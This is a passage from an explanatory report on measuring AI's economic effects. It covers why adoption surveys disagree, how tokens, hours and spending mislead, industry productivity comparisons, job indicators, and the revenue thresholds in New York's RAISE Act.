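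Investment indicators reflect what companies expect customers to want. Spending on data center buildings changes first, because companies build before they install computers, but most of the money goes to equipment. The national accounts' figures for computer purchases include ordinary office computers. One way to remove those is to count only the spending above an earlier trend, as Furman did, but Soto and colleagues warn that this gets less reliable over time, as other changes affect computer purchases. Investment figures also don't measure whether anyone uses the new capacity.

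To find out how many people and firms use AI, statisticians have to ask them.

### Why surveys gave 18%, 41% and 78%

Three American surveys from late 2025 seem to contradict each other. The Federal Reserve compares them in a staff note.

| Survey | Who answers | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Firms that use AI | 18% |
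| Real-Time Population Survey | Working-age adults | Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

All three figures could be true of the same economy. Suppose a country has 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 2,710, for a total of 3,700 workers. The large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, which is 18% of firms. Those 18 firms employ 2,880 people, or 78% of all workers. If 1,520 of these people use AI themselves, 41% of all workers do.

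American employment is less concentrated than that, but the same effect occurs. The next table combines the Federal Reserve's data on firm sizes with Census Bureau adoption rates for October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged those adoption rates over six surveys. The rate for the smallest firms is a simple average of the rates for four narrower size groups.

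| Employees | Firms that use AI | Share of all firms | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

If every firm counts equally, the adoption rate is

(0.95 × 22.6) + (0.026 × 27.9) + (0.015 × 33.5) + (0.009 × 40.7) ≈ 23%

If each firm counts in proportion to its staff, the rate is

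(0.266 × 22.6) + (0.076 × 27.9) + (0.097 × 33.5) + (0.562 × 40.7) ≈ 34%

The true employment-weighted rate is probably somewhat higher, because the largest firms in the top group are likely to use AI more than those with 250 staff. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting by employment raised the Census Bureau's rate from 18% to 32% in data from the winter of 2025–26.

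Weighting therefore explains about 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%. The Federal Reserve attributes "a considerable share" of the gap to the mix of firm sizes in each survey. That seems overstated, because even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI, and smaller firms used it at the October rates, the employment-weighted rate would be only about 68%.

The rest of the gap must come from how people answer. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture significant use, and some respondents may still read it that way. Executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI. About 10–11% of respondents to the Bureau's survey say they don't know, but excluding them would raise the 18% figure only to about 20%. Staff also use AI without a company decision. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported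 using it in a business function.

The 78% also covers every kind of AI, including older machine learning. The Atlanta Fed's figure for language models alone was 54%, much closer to the 41% of workers who used generative AI. The 54% should be higher than the 41% because it counts everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never use a chatbot. The Federal Reserve treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI at work.

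### How a change of question looked like growth

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions". A plumbing company that uses a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Measured adoption rose from about 10% to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*.

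The size of the jump differed by industry. The rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 points, or more than 150%, while the rate for professional services rose by 10.6 points, or 47%. Someone who joined the two series would conclude that manufacturers had suddenly begun to adopt AI much faster than professional services firms.

The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. To comply with an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Willison wonders whether the new name will confuse people. The question's new examples, such as data analysis and forecasting, might affect answers more, because they could remind respondents of software their firm already uses.

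Results for large firms are also noisy, because only about 2% of the Census Bureau survey's roughly 20,000 responses come from firms with at least 250 employees. With around 440 answers, chance alone can move a single survey's figure by three points. In September 2025 Apollo published a chart of the bureau's data, titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, which showed adoption at these firms slipping from about 14% to 12%. The chart averaged several surveys, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. On the new question, the rate for these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

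Only around 10% of the businesses the Census Bureau contacted during the winter answered, according to Bonney and colleagues. If firms that use AI are more or less willing to answer than other firms, the published rate of AI use is wrong, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it.

### The latest readings

Lichtenberg reported in early December 2026 that 25.0% of American businesses used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. The share using AI had been between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

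Firms' forecasts of AI use may be a useful early indicator, though their errors have changed direction. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's summary of a BEA working paper. By late 2025 the forecasts were nearly right. In the latest reading, actual use was 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier.

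Surveys of workers have been less steady. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that the share of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey who used generative AI for work rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026. By August it had fallen to 40.5%, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Each wave of the survey has about 4,500 respondents, so a fall of almost five points is larger than chance would normally produce. Summer holidays might reduce the hours people spend using AI, but they shouldn't much affect whether people use it at all. Businesses reported more use over the same months, so one wave isn't enough to conclude that workers are abandoning AI.

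Surveys that ask similar questions can also give very different levels.

| Source | Who counts as a user | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, on a study by Gallup and two partners | Uses AI at least weekly | 28% |
| FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, second quarter of 2026 | Used generative AI for work last week | 39% |
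| Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, summer 2026 | Uses AI for work at least monthly | 45% |
| CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*, on Census Bureau data from August 2026 | Uses AI on the job | 55% |

The FRED Blog's series, which comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, showed weekly AI use at 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Comparing that with the 28% in Gallup's study would suggest no growth in two years, although the FRED series rose by 11 points. Analysts should therefore judge growth by changes within one survey and treat the level as uncertain by ten points or more.

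### Measuring depth of use

Adoption rates don't show how much each firm uses AI. Among the adopters that Bonney and colleagues studied, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) describes current adoption across occupations as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% do at least half use it. Fewer than 3% of individual job tasks are ones on which at least half of workers use AI.

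Researchers measure how heavily people use AI mainly through days or hours of use, time saved, tokens and spending.

**Days and hours of use.** Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The six-day cutoff leaves out people who use AI every working day but not at weekends. Epoch AI (2026) has since started a monthly poll whose top answer is "5 or more days", so comparing its top group with the six-day group would show an increase even if nobody changed their habits.

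In August, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI. If the 40.5% who use it for work account for all of that time, they spend about 13% of their hours using it, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week. Executives use it less, averaging 1.5 hours a week in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.

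Hours of use become less informative as AI needs less supervision. A programmer who spends two hours writing code with a chatbot may later spend ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that works for the rest of the day. The programmer now relies on AI much more, but the hours of use have fallen by more than 90%.

The Real-Time Population Survey asks people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. In August, the reported savings equaled 2.1% of all working hours, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week for the average worker, including those who don't use AI. If people filled that time with equally productive work, output per hour would be 2.1% higher than without AI.

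The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect on growth. Time saved rose 0.6 percentage points in a year and a half, from 1.6% of hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in spring 2026. That would have added about 0.4 points a year to productivity growth.

The 0.4 is more likely to be too high than too low. People have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and they would never have done some of it otherwise. Workers may also spend the saved time on breaks, or create extra work for colleagues who have to correct the results. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American executives in which measured gains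 also lagged behind the gains that executives perceived.

Average time saved doesn't show how unevenly the savings are spread. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, which included about 20,000 workers, 55% did not use AI regularly, and 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved. When they valued each worker's saved hours by household income, the top 10% accounted for 68% of the total. The average could therefore rise because a few programmers save another day each week, with no change for anyone else. Some employers also seem to claim the saved time. At workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers said their employer now expects more work, compared with 25% where only a few people use it.

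**Tokens.** AI companies sometimes report how many tokens their models process. The total is

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

Total token use is the number of users times tasks per user times tokens per task, and only the first two terms measure how widely or often people use AI. Suppose a million people each give a model five tasks a day, and each task takes 1,000 tokens, for a total of 5 billion tokens a day. If a new model reasons at greater length and uses 10,000 tokens per task, the total rises to 50 billion, although the same people are giving it the same tasks. The answers may well be better, but that is an improvement in capability rather than evidence that its use has spread.

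Token counts can also understate growth in use because, as Soto and colleagues point out, a more capable model may need fewer tokens for the same task. But Korinek and McKelvey found that answers became about 2.2 times longer each year. If length keeps growing at that rate, a tenfold rise in tokens over a year means only about 4.5 times as many answers. The Federal Reserve also notes that a few uses, such as software engineering, could account for much of the demand, so a large total needn't mean wide use.

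Conversations with AI contain more information than token counts, and AI companies have begun to classify them by the kind of work involved. Bick and colleagues find that these classifications put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. Each company's records also cover only its own customers.

Spending per worker, like revenue, leaves out free use. According to *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026), 49% of adults have used a chatbot, while PNC Bank's card data suggest that about 2% of American households pay for a generative AI subscription. Household card data also miss subscriptions that employers pay for.

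A company's spending on AI can be misleading too. A firm that buys each employee a $20-a-month licence spends $240 per worker a year whether they use it every day or never. If the firm pays by usage instead, ten programmers could account for most of the bill. And if prices keep falling 13-fold a year, the same spending per worker could buy 13 times as much work from AI a year later.

The next table shows how three of these measures respond to the same events, for a firm that pays by usage.

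| What happens | Tokens | Spending | Hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models reason ten times as long about each task | 10 times | Up to 10 times | Same |
| The price of each task halves | Same | Half | Same |
| Workers give AI twice as many tasks | Double | Double | Double |
| Workers hand long tasks to agents | Up | Up | Down |

The measures agree only in the third row. In the first two rows, use has not changed, so a good indicator would not change either. In the last row, use has deepened, but hours of use have fallen.

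### Productivity in more and less exposed industries

If AI raises productivity, the effect should appear first in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues put information, finance, and professional and business services in a high-exposure group, and industries such as construction, transport and hospitality in a low-exposure group. Labour productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, but the trends in both have been fairly consistent over time, so AI can't explain a gap that existed before it. A widening gap would be early evidence of an effect, although it could also have other causes.

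Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, looked for a widening gap with a method called difference-in-differences. They followed 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023 and counted an industry as a heavy user if its sector ranked in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. Their equation is

y = industry effect + year effect + β × (heavy user × after 2021) + error

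The industry effect accounts for permanent differences between industries, such as software companies always growing faster than restaurants. The year effect accounts for anything that affects all industries equally. β is the remaining extra change in the heavy users after 2021. The same estimates can be calculated from the table of average growth rates, in percent a year.

| | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
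|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity (TFP), heavy users | 0.75 | 2.01 | +1.26 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.47 | −0.41 | −0.88 |
| Labour productivity, heavy users | 2.91 | 2.99 | +0.08 |
| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.24 | 0.02 | −1.22 |

For TFP, β is 1.26 + 0.88, or about 2.1 points a year. For labour productivity it is 0.08 + 1.22, or 1.3 points. Almost all of the labour productivity result comes from a slump in the other industries, because growth among the heavy users barely changed. Something other than AI could easily explain that slump, since restaurants, shops and transport companies were still coming out of the pandemic.

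OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so one of the two "after" years had almost no generative AI in it. In 2022 only 5.2% of companies reported using AI, including those that had only tested it, and another 24.6% didn't know whether they used it. Suppose AI users produced 10% of a heavy-use industry's output. To raise the industry's annual TFP growth by 2.1 points, they would have had to raise their own by 21 points. Gains that large are not plausible for the AI tools of 2022.

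The result was weaker when heavy users were defined by their AI use in 2018, which added finance to the group, removed educational services and kept the other four sectors. The TFP estimate fell from 2.1 to 0.9 points and the labour productivity estimate from 1.3 to 0.55, and neither of the lower estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. The smaller effect with finance in the group is awkward for an AI explanation, because finance is now one of the heaviest users of AI.

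The weaker result doesn't rule out an effect of AI, because the 0.9 has a standard error of about 1 and so is consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost 3 points. There are only 11 heavy-use industries with two years of data each, and Highfill and Samuels weight small and large industries equally. They recommend more detailed and consistent surveys of AI use, which would make later versions of this test much more informative.

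Overall American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues find that most of the increase began before generative AI spread. Something else must have caused the earlier part, and it may still be contributing. Carollo and colleagues still expect AI to have large effects on productivity later.

Goldman Sachs also found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). These findings are compatible. If AI made people 30% more productive in the 5.3% of working hours they spend with it, output per hour across the economy would be about 1.6% higher. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.4 points a year, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other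 causes of productivity growth. The J-curve, in which firms spend on reorganising before they see any gain, would make it even harder to detect.

### Jobs

Employment indicators also make it hard to separate AI's effects from other causes. According to Tabarrok, in a Census Bureau survey between November 2025 and February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Firms can more easily judge whether AI caused a layoff than whether it kept them from advertising a job, and Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers through slower hiring.

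Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman's model put AI's net drag on jobs in affected industries at about 11,000 a month as of June. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but if it is roughly right, the layoff count misses at least half of the effect. Soto and colleagues therefore also follow unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 and job openings in the information sector. These figures reflect slower hiring as well as layoffs, but interest rates and the business cycle also affect them.

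### Eleven indicators compared

The lag in this table is the usual wait for the data. It does not include any delay between using AI and seeing its effects.

| Indicator | What it measures | Lag | Main distortion | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length tests | Length of software tasks that AI completes half of the time | Days to weeks after a release | Leaves out cost and the work of fitting AI into a firm | What can AI do? |
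| Cost of reaching a fixed test score | Cheapest way to get answers of a given quality | Weeks | Leaves out retries and human checking | Is AI becoming cheap enough for wider use? |
| Big technology companies' capital expenditure | Spending on data centers and other long-lived assets | About a month after each quarter | Includes other projects, omits leases | How much demand do these companies expect? |
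| Share of firms using AI | Businesses that report any use | Two to three weeks | Counts a corner shop the same as a giant | Is AI reaching more businesses? |
| Employment-weighted adoption | Workers whose employer uses AI | Months | Counts staff who never use it | How many workers might have access? |
| Share of workers using AI | People who report using it for their job | One to three months | Self-reports and swings between waves | How many people work with AI? |
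| Time saved | Hours that users think AI has saved them | One to three months | Guesswork, and averages that hide a few heavy users | How large could the productivity gain be so far? |
| Tokens processed | Amount of text that models read and write | Days, where companies publish it | Longer reasoning on the same tasks | How fast is the models' workload growing? |
| AI spending per worker | What employers pay for AI | One to three months | Falling prices, free use and unused licences | How much do employers think AI is worth, at a minimum? |
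| Productivity gap between more and less exposed industries | Difference in output growth per hour or per unit of input | Months for broad sectors, about two years for detailed accounts | Older trends and unrelated shocks | Is AI raising output where people use it most? |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | Job cuts for which employers name AI as the reason | Weeks | Employers choose the reason, and hiring freezes don't count | How do employers explain their cuts? |

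## How should analysts and policymakers check a claim about AI and the economy?

Seven questions catch most of the errors in claims about AI and the economy.

1. Is the figure a stock or a flow? Market value belongs beside other stocks, and revenue beside other flows.
2. What period does it cover? For a fast-growing company, a year's revenue and a run rate based on 28 days can differ by a factor of two or more.
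3. Is it gross or net of inputs and imports? Only value added can be a share of GDP, and spending on imported servers raises investment without raising GDP.
4. Is it nominal or real? If it is real, the answer depends on a price index.
5. Is it a measurement or a forecast? Some charts mix the two.
6. What is it compared with? Last year, another country and an economy without AI are different baselines.
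7. Is it evidence of capability, diffusion, output or expected profit?

Starting with the last one often saves time. If someone cites slow GDP growth as evidence that AI models are weak, adjusting GDP for imports or inflation won't help, because GDP doesn't measure what models can do.

### Two British examples

Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (August 2026) reports that British GDP rose 0.4% in the second quarter. Nearly half of this growth came from the information and communications sector, and investment in computer hardware surged.

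The growth figure is adjusted for inflation, and an industry's contribution to GDP is its value added, so there is no double counting. The 0.4% covers one quarter, or about 1.6% at an annual rate. But the hardware figure does not subtract imports, and Britain buys most of its computers from abroad.

The biggest problem is the comparison. Reuters compares the sector with its own size a quarter earlier, but a claim about AI needs a comparison with how the sector would have done without AI. The sector also includes broadcasters, phone companies and programmers who build payroll systems. It contributed a little under 0.2 percentage points to growth. If AI was behind 25% of that, it added about 0.05 points, or an eighth of the quarter's growth. If AI was behind all of it, the share was almost half. The published figures are consistent with either answer. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the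 UK economy using a thematic account*, published a month later by the UK's Office for National Statistics, says AI is not visible enough in economic statistics to fully isolate its impact. The growth is real, but the headline is overstated.

Other British figures from August could make AI look weaker than it is. City AM's *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI’s growth contributions questioned* puts business investment in digital infrastructure at about £11.6 billion in 2024. The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025* covers the following year. Together they suggest that investment fell by 3% during an AI boom.

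Before drawing that conclusion, an analyst should check that both figures use the same prices and the same version of the data. Coverage matters even more. According to The Next Web, the measure leaves out cooling systems, power distribution equipment and server racks. It also misses data centers owned by property companies, because statisticians classify those companies as real estate. Suppose total spending on data centers rises from £10 billion to £12 billion, while property companies' share rises from 10% to 30%. The measure would fall from £9 billion to £8.4 billion. Even a complete figure wouldn't show how much AI British firms use, since they can use models that run in data centers abroad.

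### Interest rates

When GDP grows quickly, a central bank has to judge whether AI is adding to demand or to supply, because the two call for different interest rates. Suppose an economy can produce 100 and people want to buy 100. If a data center boom raises what they want to buy to 102 while the economy can still produce only 100, prices face upward pressure, and the bank has a reason to raise rates. If AI instead raises what the economy can produce to 102, output can grow without that pressure, and the bank can cut rates or leave them alone. GDP could grow by 2% in either case, at least for a while.

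Imports weaken the effect of a boom on demand. If three-quarters of the extra spending goes on foreign equipment, as Furman assumed for the US, only 0.5 of the extra 2 goes to domestic producers. A data center adds to demand during construction and to supply once customers use it. Hopes of higher productivity can also raise share prices, and therefore spending, years before any gains occur.

A rise in output per hour doesn't by itself show that firms have become more efficient, because it also happens when firms lose customers and cut staff faster than output falls. Brookings suggests comparing productivity with a measure of AI use, reasoning that if both rise in the same industry, technology probably caused the gain. That inference seems too quick, because a firm that is losing customers may buy AI to cut staff.

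Errors in price indices also affect interest rates. Suppose household spending grows by 5%, which statisticians divide into 3% inflation and 2% real growth. If they missed price falls in AI services that would have lowered measured inflation by half a point, inflation and real growth were both really 2.5%. A central bank with a 2% target would then think inflation was a full point too high when it was only half a point too high. The error is probably much smaller today, since missed price falls in consumers' paid AI use hide at most about 0.12 points of growth a year.

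### Jobs

Labour policymakers need to know which tasks and occupations are changing, because totals can combine changes in opposite directions. Goldschlag reviews the American evidence in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. One study of payroll records found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% in relative terms. Two others found that the decline in exposed jobs began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A fourth found that remote work predicts falls in early-career hiring better than AI does.

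Highfill and Samuels found that industries that used AI heavily shifted towards workers under 25 after 2021, which looks like the opposite of the payroll result. In these industries, employment of under-25s relative to people aged 25 to 44 grew about 2.2 percentage points a year faster than in other industries. The result covers only two years and is no longer statistically significant when they define heavy AI users by AI use in 2018.

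Both results could be right, because one is about occupations and the other about industries. Suppose an industry employs 100 young programmers and 100 young support staff. If the number of programmers falls by 16% and the number of support staff rises by 25%, the industry employs 209 young people, 4.5% more than before. Someone who saw only the total would have no reason to offer retraining to programmers.

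Goldschlag proposes adding occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds from states' unemployment insurance records. These records cover millions of workers, so even a group as small as young programmers would be large enough to track. The figures come out about nine months after the period they cover. Employers must report new hires to a national directory within 20 days, and linking the figures to that directory would speed them up. Washington State already requires employers to report occupations.

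A survey's reliability also depends on who answers it. Workers know which tasks they do with AI, but they can't reliably explain why their employer has stopped hiring. Goldschlag would ask workers about tasks and ask employers how many hires and layoffs they attribute to AI.

### Revenue as a threshold in safety law

Safety law needs evidence of what models can do, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses computing power and revenue as substitutes. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who develops such a model must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

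Only large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Only they can be fined under the law, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no such fine. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by then.

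A revenue test is practical because regulators can read revenue from a company's accounts, and the threshold spares start-ups most of the work. The threshold easily covers today's leading labs, since OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025 and Anthropic $4.6 billion. Counting affiliates' revenue also prevents a company like Google from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

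But revenue measures paid use, and a developer can have a dangerous model without many paying customers. The original version of the law used a measure closer to capability. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it defined large developers by their total spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million. The table applies both tests to developers that have all trained a frontier model.

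| Developer | More than $500 million of revenue last year | More than $100 million spent on training |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in 2025, judged on its 2024 revenue | Missed | Probably covered |
| A lab that has spent $1 billion on training and sells nothing | Missed | Covered |
| A lab that publishes its model weights and earns little when others host the model | Missed | Covered if training cost enough |
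| A retailer with $50 billion of sales that trains one frontier model for $80 million | Covered | Missed |

The first row assumes that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose from $100 million to $1 billion during 2024, which would put its revenue for that year at about $390 million. If the law had been in force, Anthropic would have avoided the heavier duties throughout 2025, even though its run rate was about $9 billion by the end of that year.

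The delay arises because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose a lab's revenue grows tenfold a year and totals just under $500 million in one calendar year. By the end of that year, the lab is selling at an annual rate of about $1.3 billion. It still does not count as large during the next year, and by the end of that year its annual rate is nearly $13 billion. A test based on the latest quarter would shorten the delay.

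"Gross revenue" can also be ambiguous, and the Act's list of definitions does not cover it. If a lab's customers pay $520 million through cloud partners that keep 10%, the lab's revenue is $520 million if it reports gross and $468 million if it reports net.

The gap matters most for models that developers use only internally. The Act calls for risk assessments of internal use because it can be dangerous, but the duty to send them depends on revenue, and internal use brings in none.

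The computing threshold could also miss capable models. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold. Developers can also distil a large model, training a smaller one on its outputs to reach similar abilities cheaply. The original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, but the amended definition doesn't mention them.

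New York could close much of the gap by treating a developer as large if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test. A trigger based on tests of dangerous abilities would fit the law's purpose better, but it would depend on developers testing their models thoroughly and reporting the results honestly. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version of the law that would require independent audits, which could make such a trigger more reliable.

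The Act handles stocks and flows carefully in one place. An incident can count as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion of property damage, but a fall in share value does not count as damage. Otherwise, a minor failure could legally count as a catastrophe if news of it cut 1% from the market value of a company worth more than $100 billion.

### Better official statistics

Statisticians have faced a similar problem before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Highfill and Samuels recall that it took about 13 years for economists to agree that information technology had contributed a lot to American growth. During that time, the BEA adopted chained measures of output and began to count software as investment. Better statistics were only part of the reason for the agreement, since economists also had more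 years of data and businesses were using far more computers.

The international standard for national accounts changed in 2025, and the UN aims for all countries to adopt the new version in 2029 or 2030. A draft of its chapter on digital products, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages but does not require countries to report them separately. If they do, investment in AI software will have its own line instead of being counted only in the software total.

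The new standard also treats data as an asset. If a shop pays its staff $10 million to build a customer database that it will use for years, GDP will include $10 million of new investment. This accounting change raises GDP even though nobody did anything differently, so analysts should compare growth before and after the change only once statisticians have revised earlier years in the same way.

Economic statistics would still miss some of AI's effects. Statisticians who value what companies make for themselves by its production cost will understate its value when AI makes it almost for free. If a company paid a composer $5,000 for an advertising jingle and now generates an equally good one for 10 cents, recorded investment falls by nearly $5,000. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) also point out in *Making AI Count* that accounts of purchases and sales miss changes in how firms work. During the Industrial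 Revolution, such accounts would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, but statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see the factory system.

The ONS is building a thematic account for AI, which will bring together AI-related figures from across the national accounts. It has identified the relevant product categories, and the account should make it easier to judge claims like the one about Britain's second quarter. The account will probably leave out free use of AI, as GDP does, because the ONS wants it to stay consistent with the core national accounts. Growth that AI brings to the industries using it will also be hard to separate from their other growth. The ONS still has to work out how to treat AI services and equipment when the owner, the machines and the users are in different countries.

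In the US, *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production* (2025), a BEA working paper, sets out a similar framework for the industries that produce AI. Highfill and Samuels want more detailed and consistent surveys of AI use, and clear definitions that separate producing AI from using it. Even then, knowing which industries use AI wouldn't show what each firm gains from it.

They raise the possibility of removing "don't know" as a survey answer because many businesses don't know whether they use AI, but this could do harm. In their own data, a survey about 2021 didn't offer that answer, and 95.2% of businesses said they did not use AI. A survey about 2022 did offer it, and 70.2% said no while 24.6% said they didn't know, a total of 94.8%. Without the option, most uncertain businesses seem to answer no, so removing it would hide the uncertainty and could understate AI use.

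Brookings proposes an AI intensity index based on records that AI providers already keep. Providers would convert text, images and other output into a common unit based on tokens, then report totals by industry and region without naming customers. The index would show how heavily each industry uses AI in near real time. But the totals would also rise when models reason longer about the same tasks, and they would miss models that companies run on their own machines. Goldschlag doubts that labs know enough about their customers to assign usage to industries, so he would have statistical agencies match the labs' customer lists to official business records under strict privacy rules.

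Brookings also expects the index to correct false narratives. It argues that if productivity growth stayed low while AI use was heavy, the benefits might be appearing in forms that GDP misses. But the same pattern would appear if people gained little from using AI. The index could show that firms use AI, but economists would need evidence on the firms' output to tell these explanations apart.

Most of Goldschlag's eleven proposals are about jobs. The most useful may be to link surveys on firms' AI use to records of their employees. Economists could then compare hiring and departures at firms that use AI with those at similar firms that don't, instead of guessing from a list of exposed occupations. He also proposes asking detailed questions about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey, whose results currently arrive about two years late. Another Census Bureau survey is due to ask businesses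 what they spent on AI in 2025, which would help fill the gap in data on AI as an intermediate input.

Even with all of these, nobody would observe the jobs that firms would have offered without AI. Asking managers helps for a while, because they remember how the firm worked before. Goldschlag expects their answers to become less useful as firms change other things alongside AI and managers can no longer separate the effects. Some workers also use AI without knowing it, because it is built into ordinary software. He therefore wants more funding for researchers who use the agencies' confidential records of individual firms to look for comparisons that isolate AI's effect.
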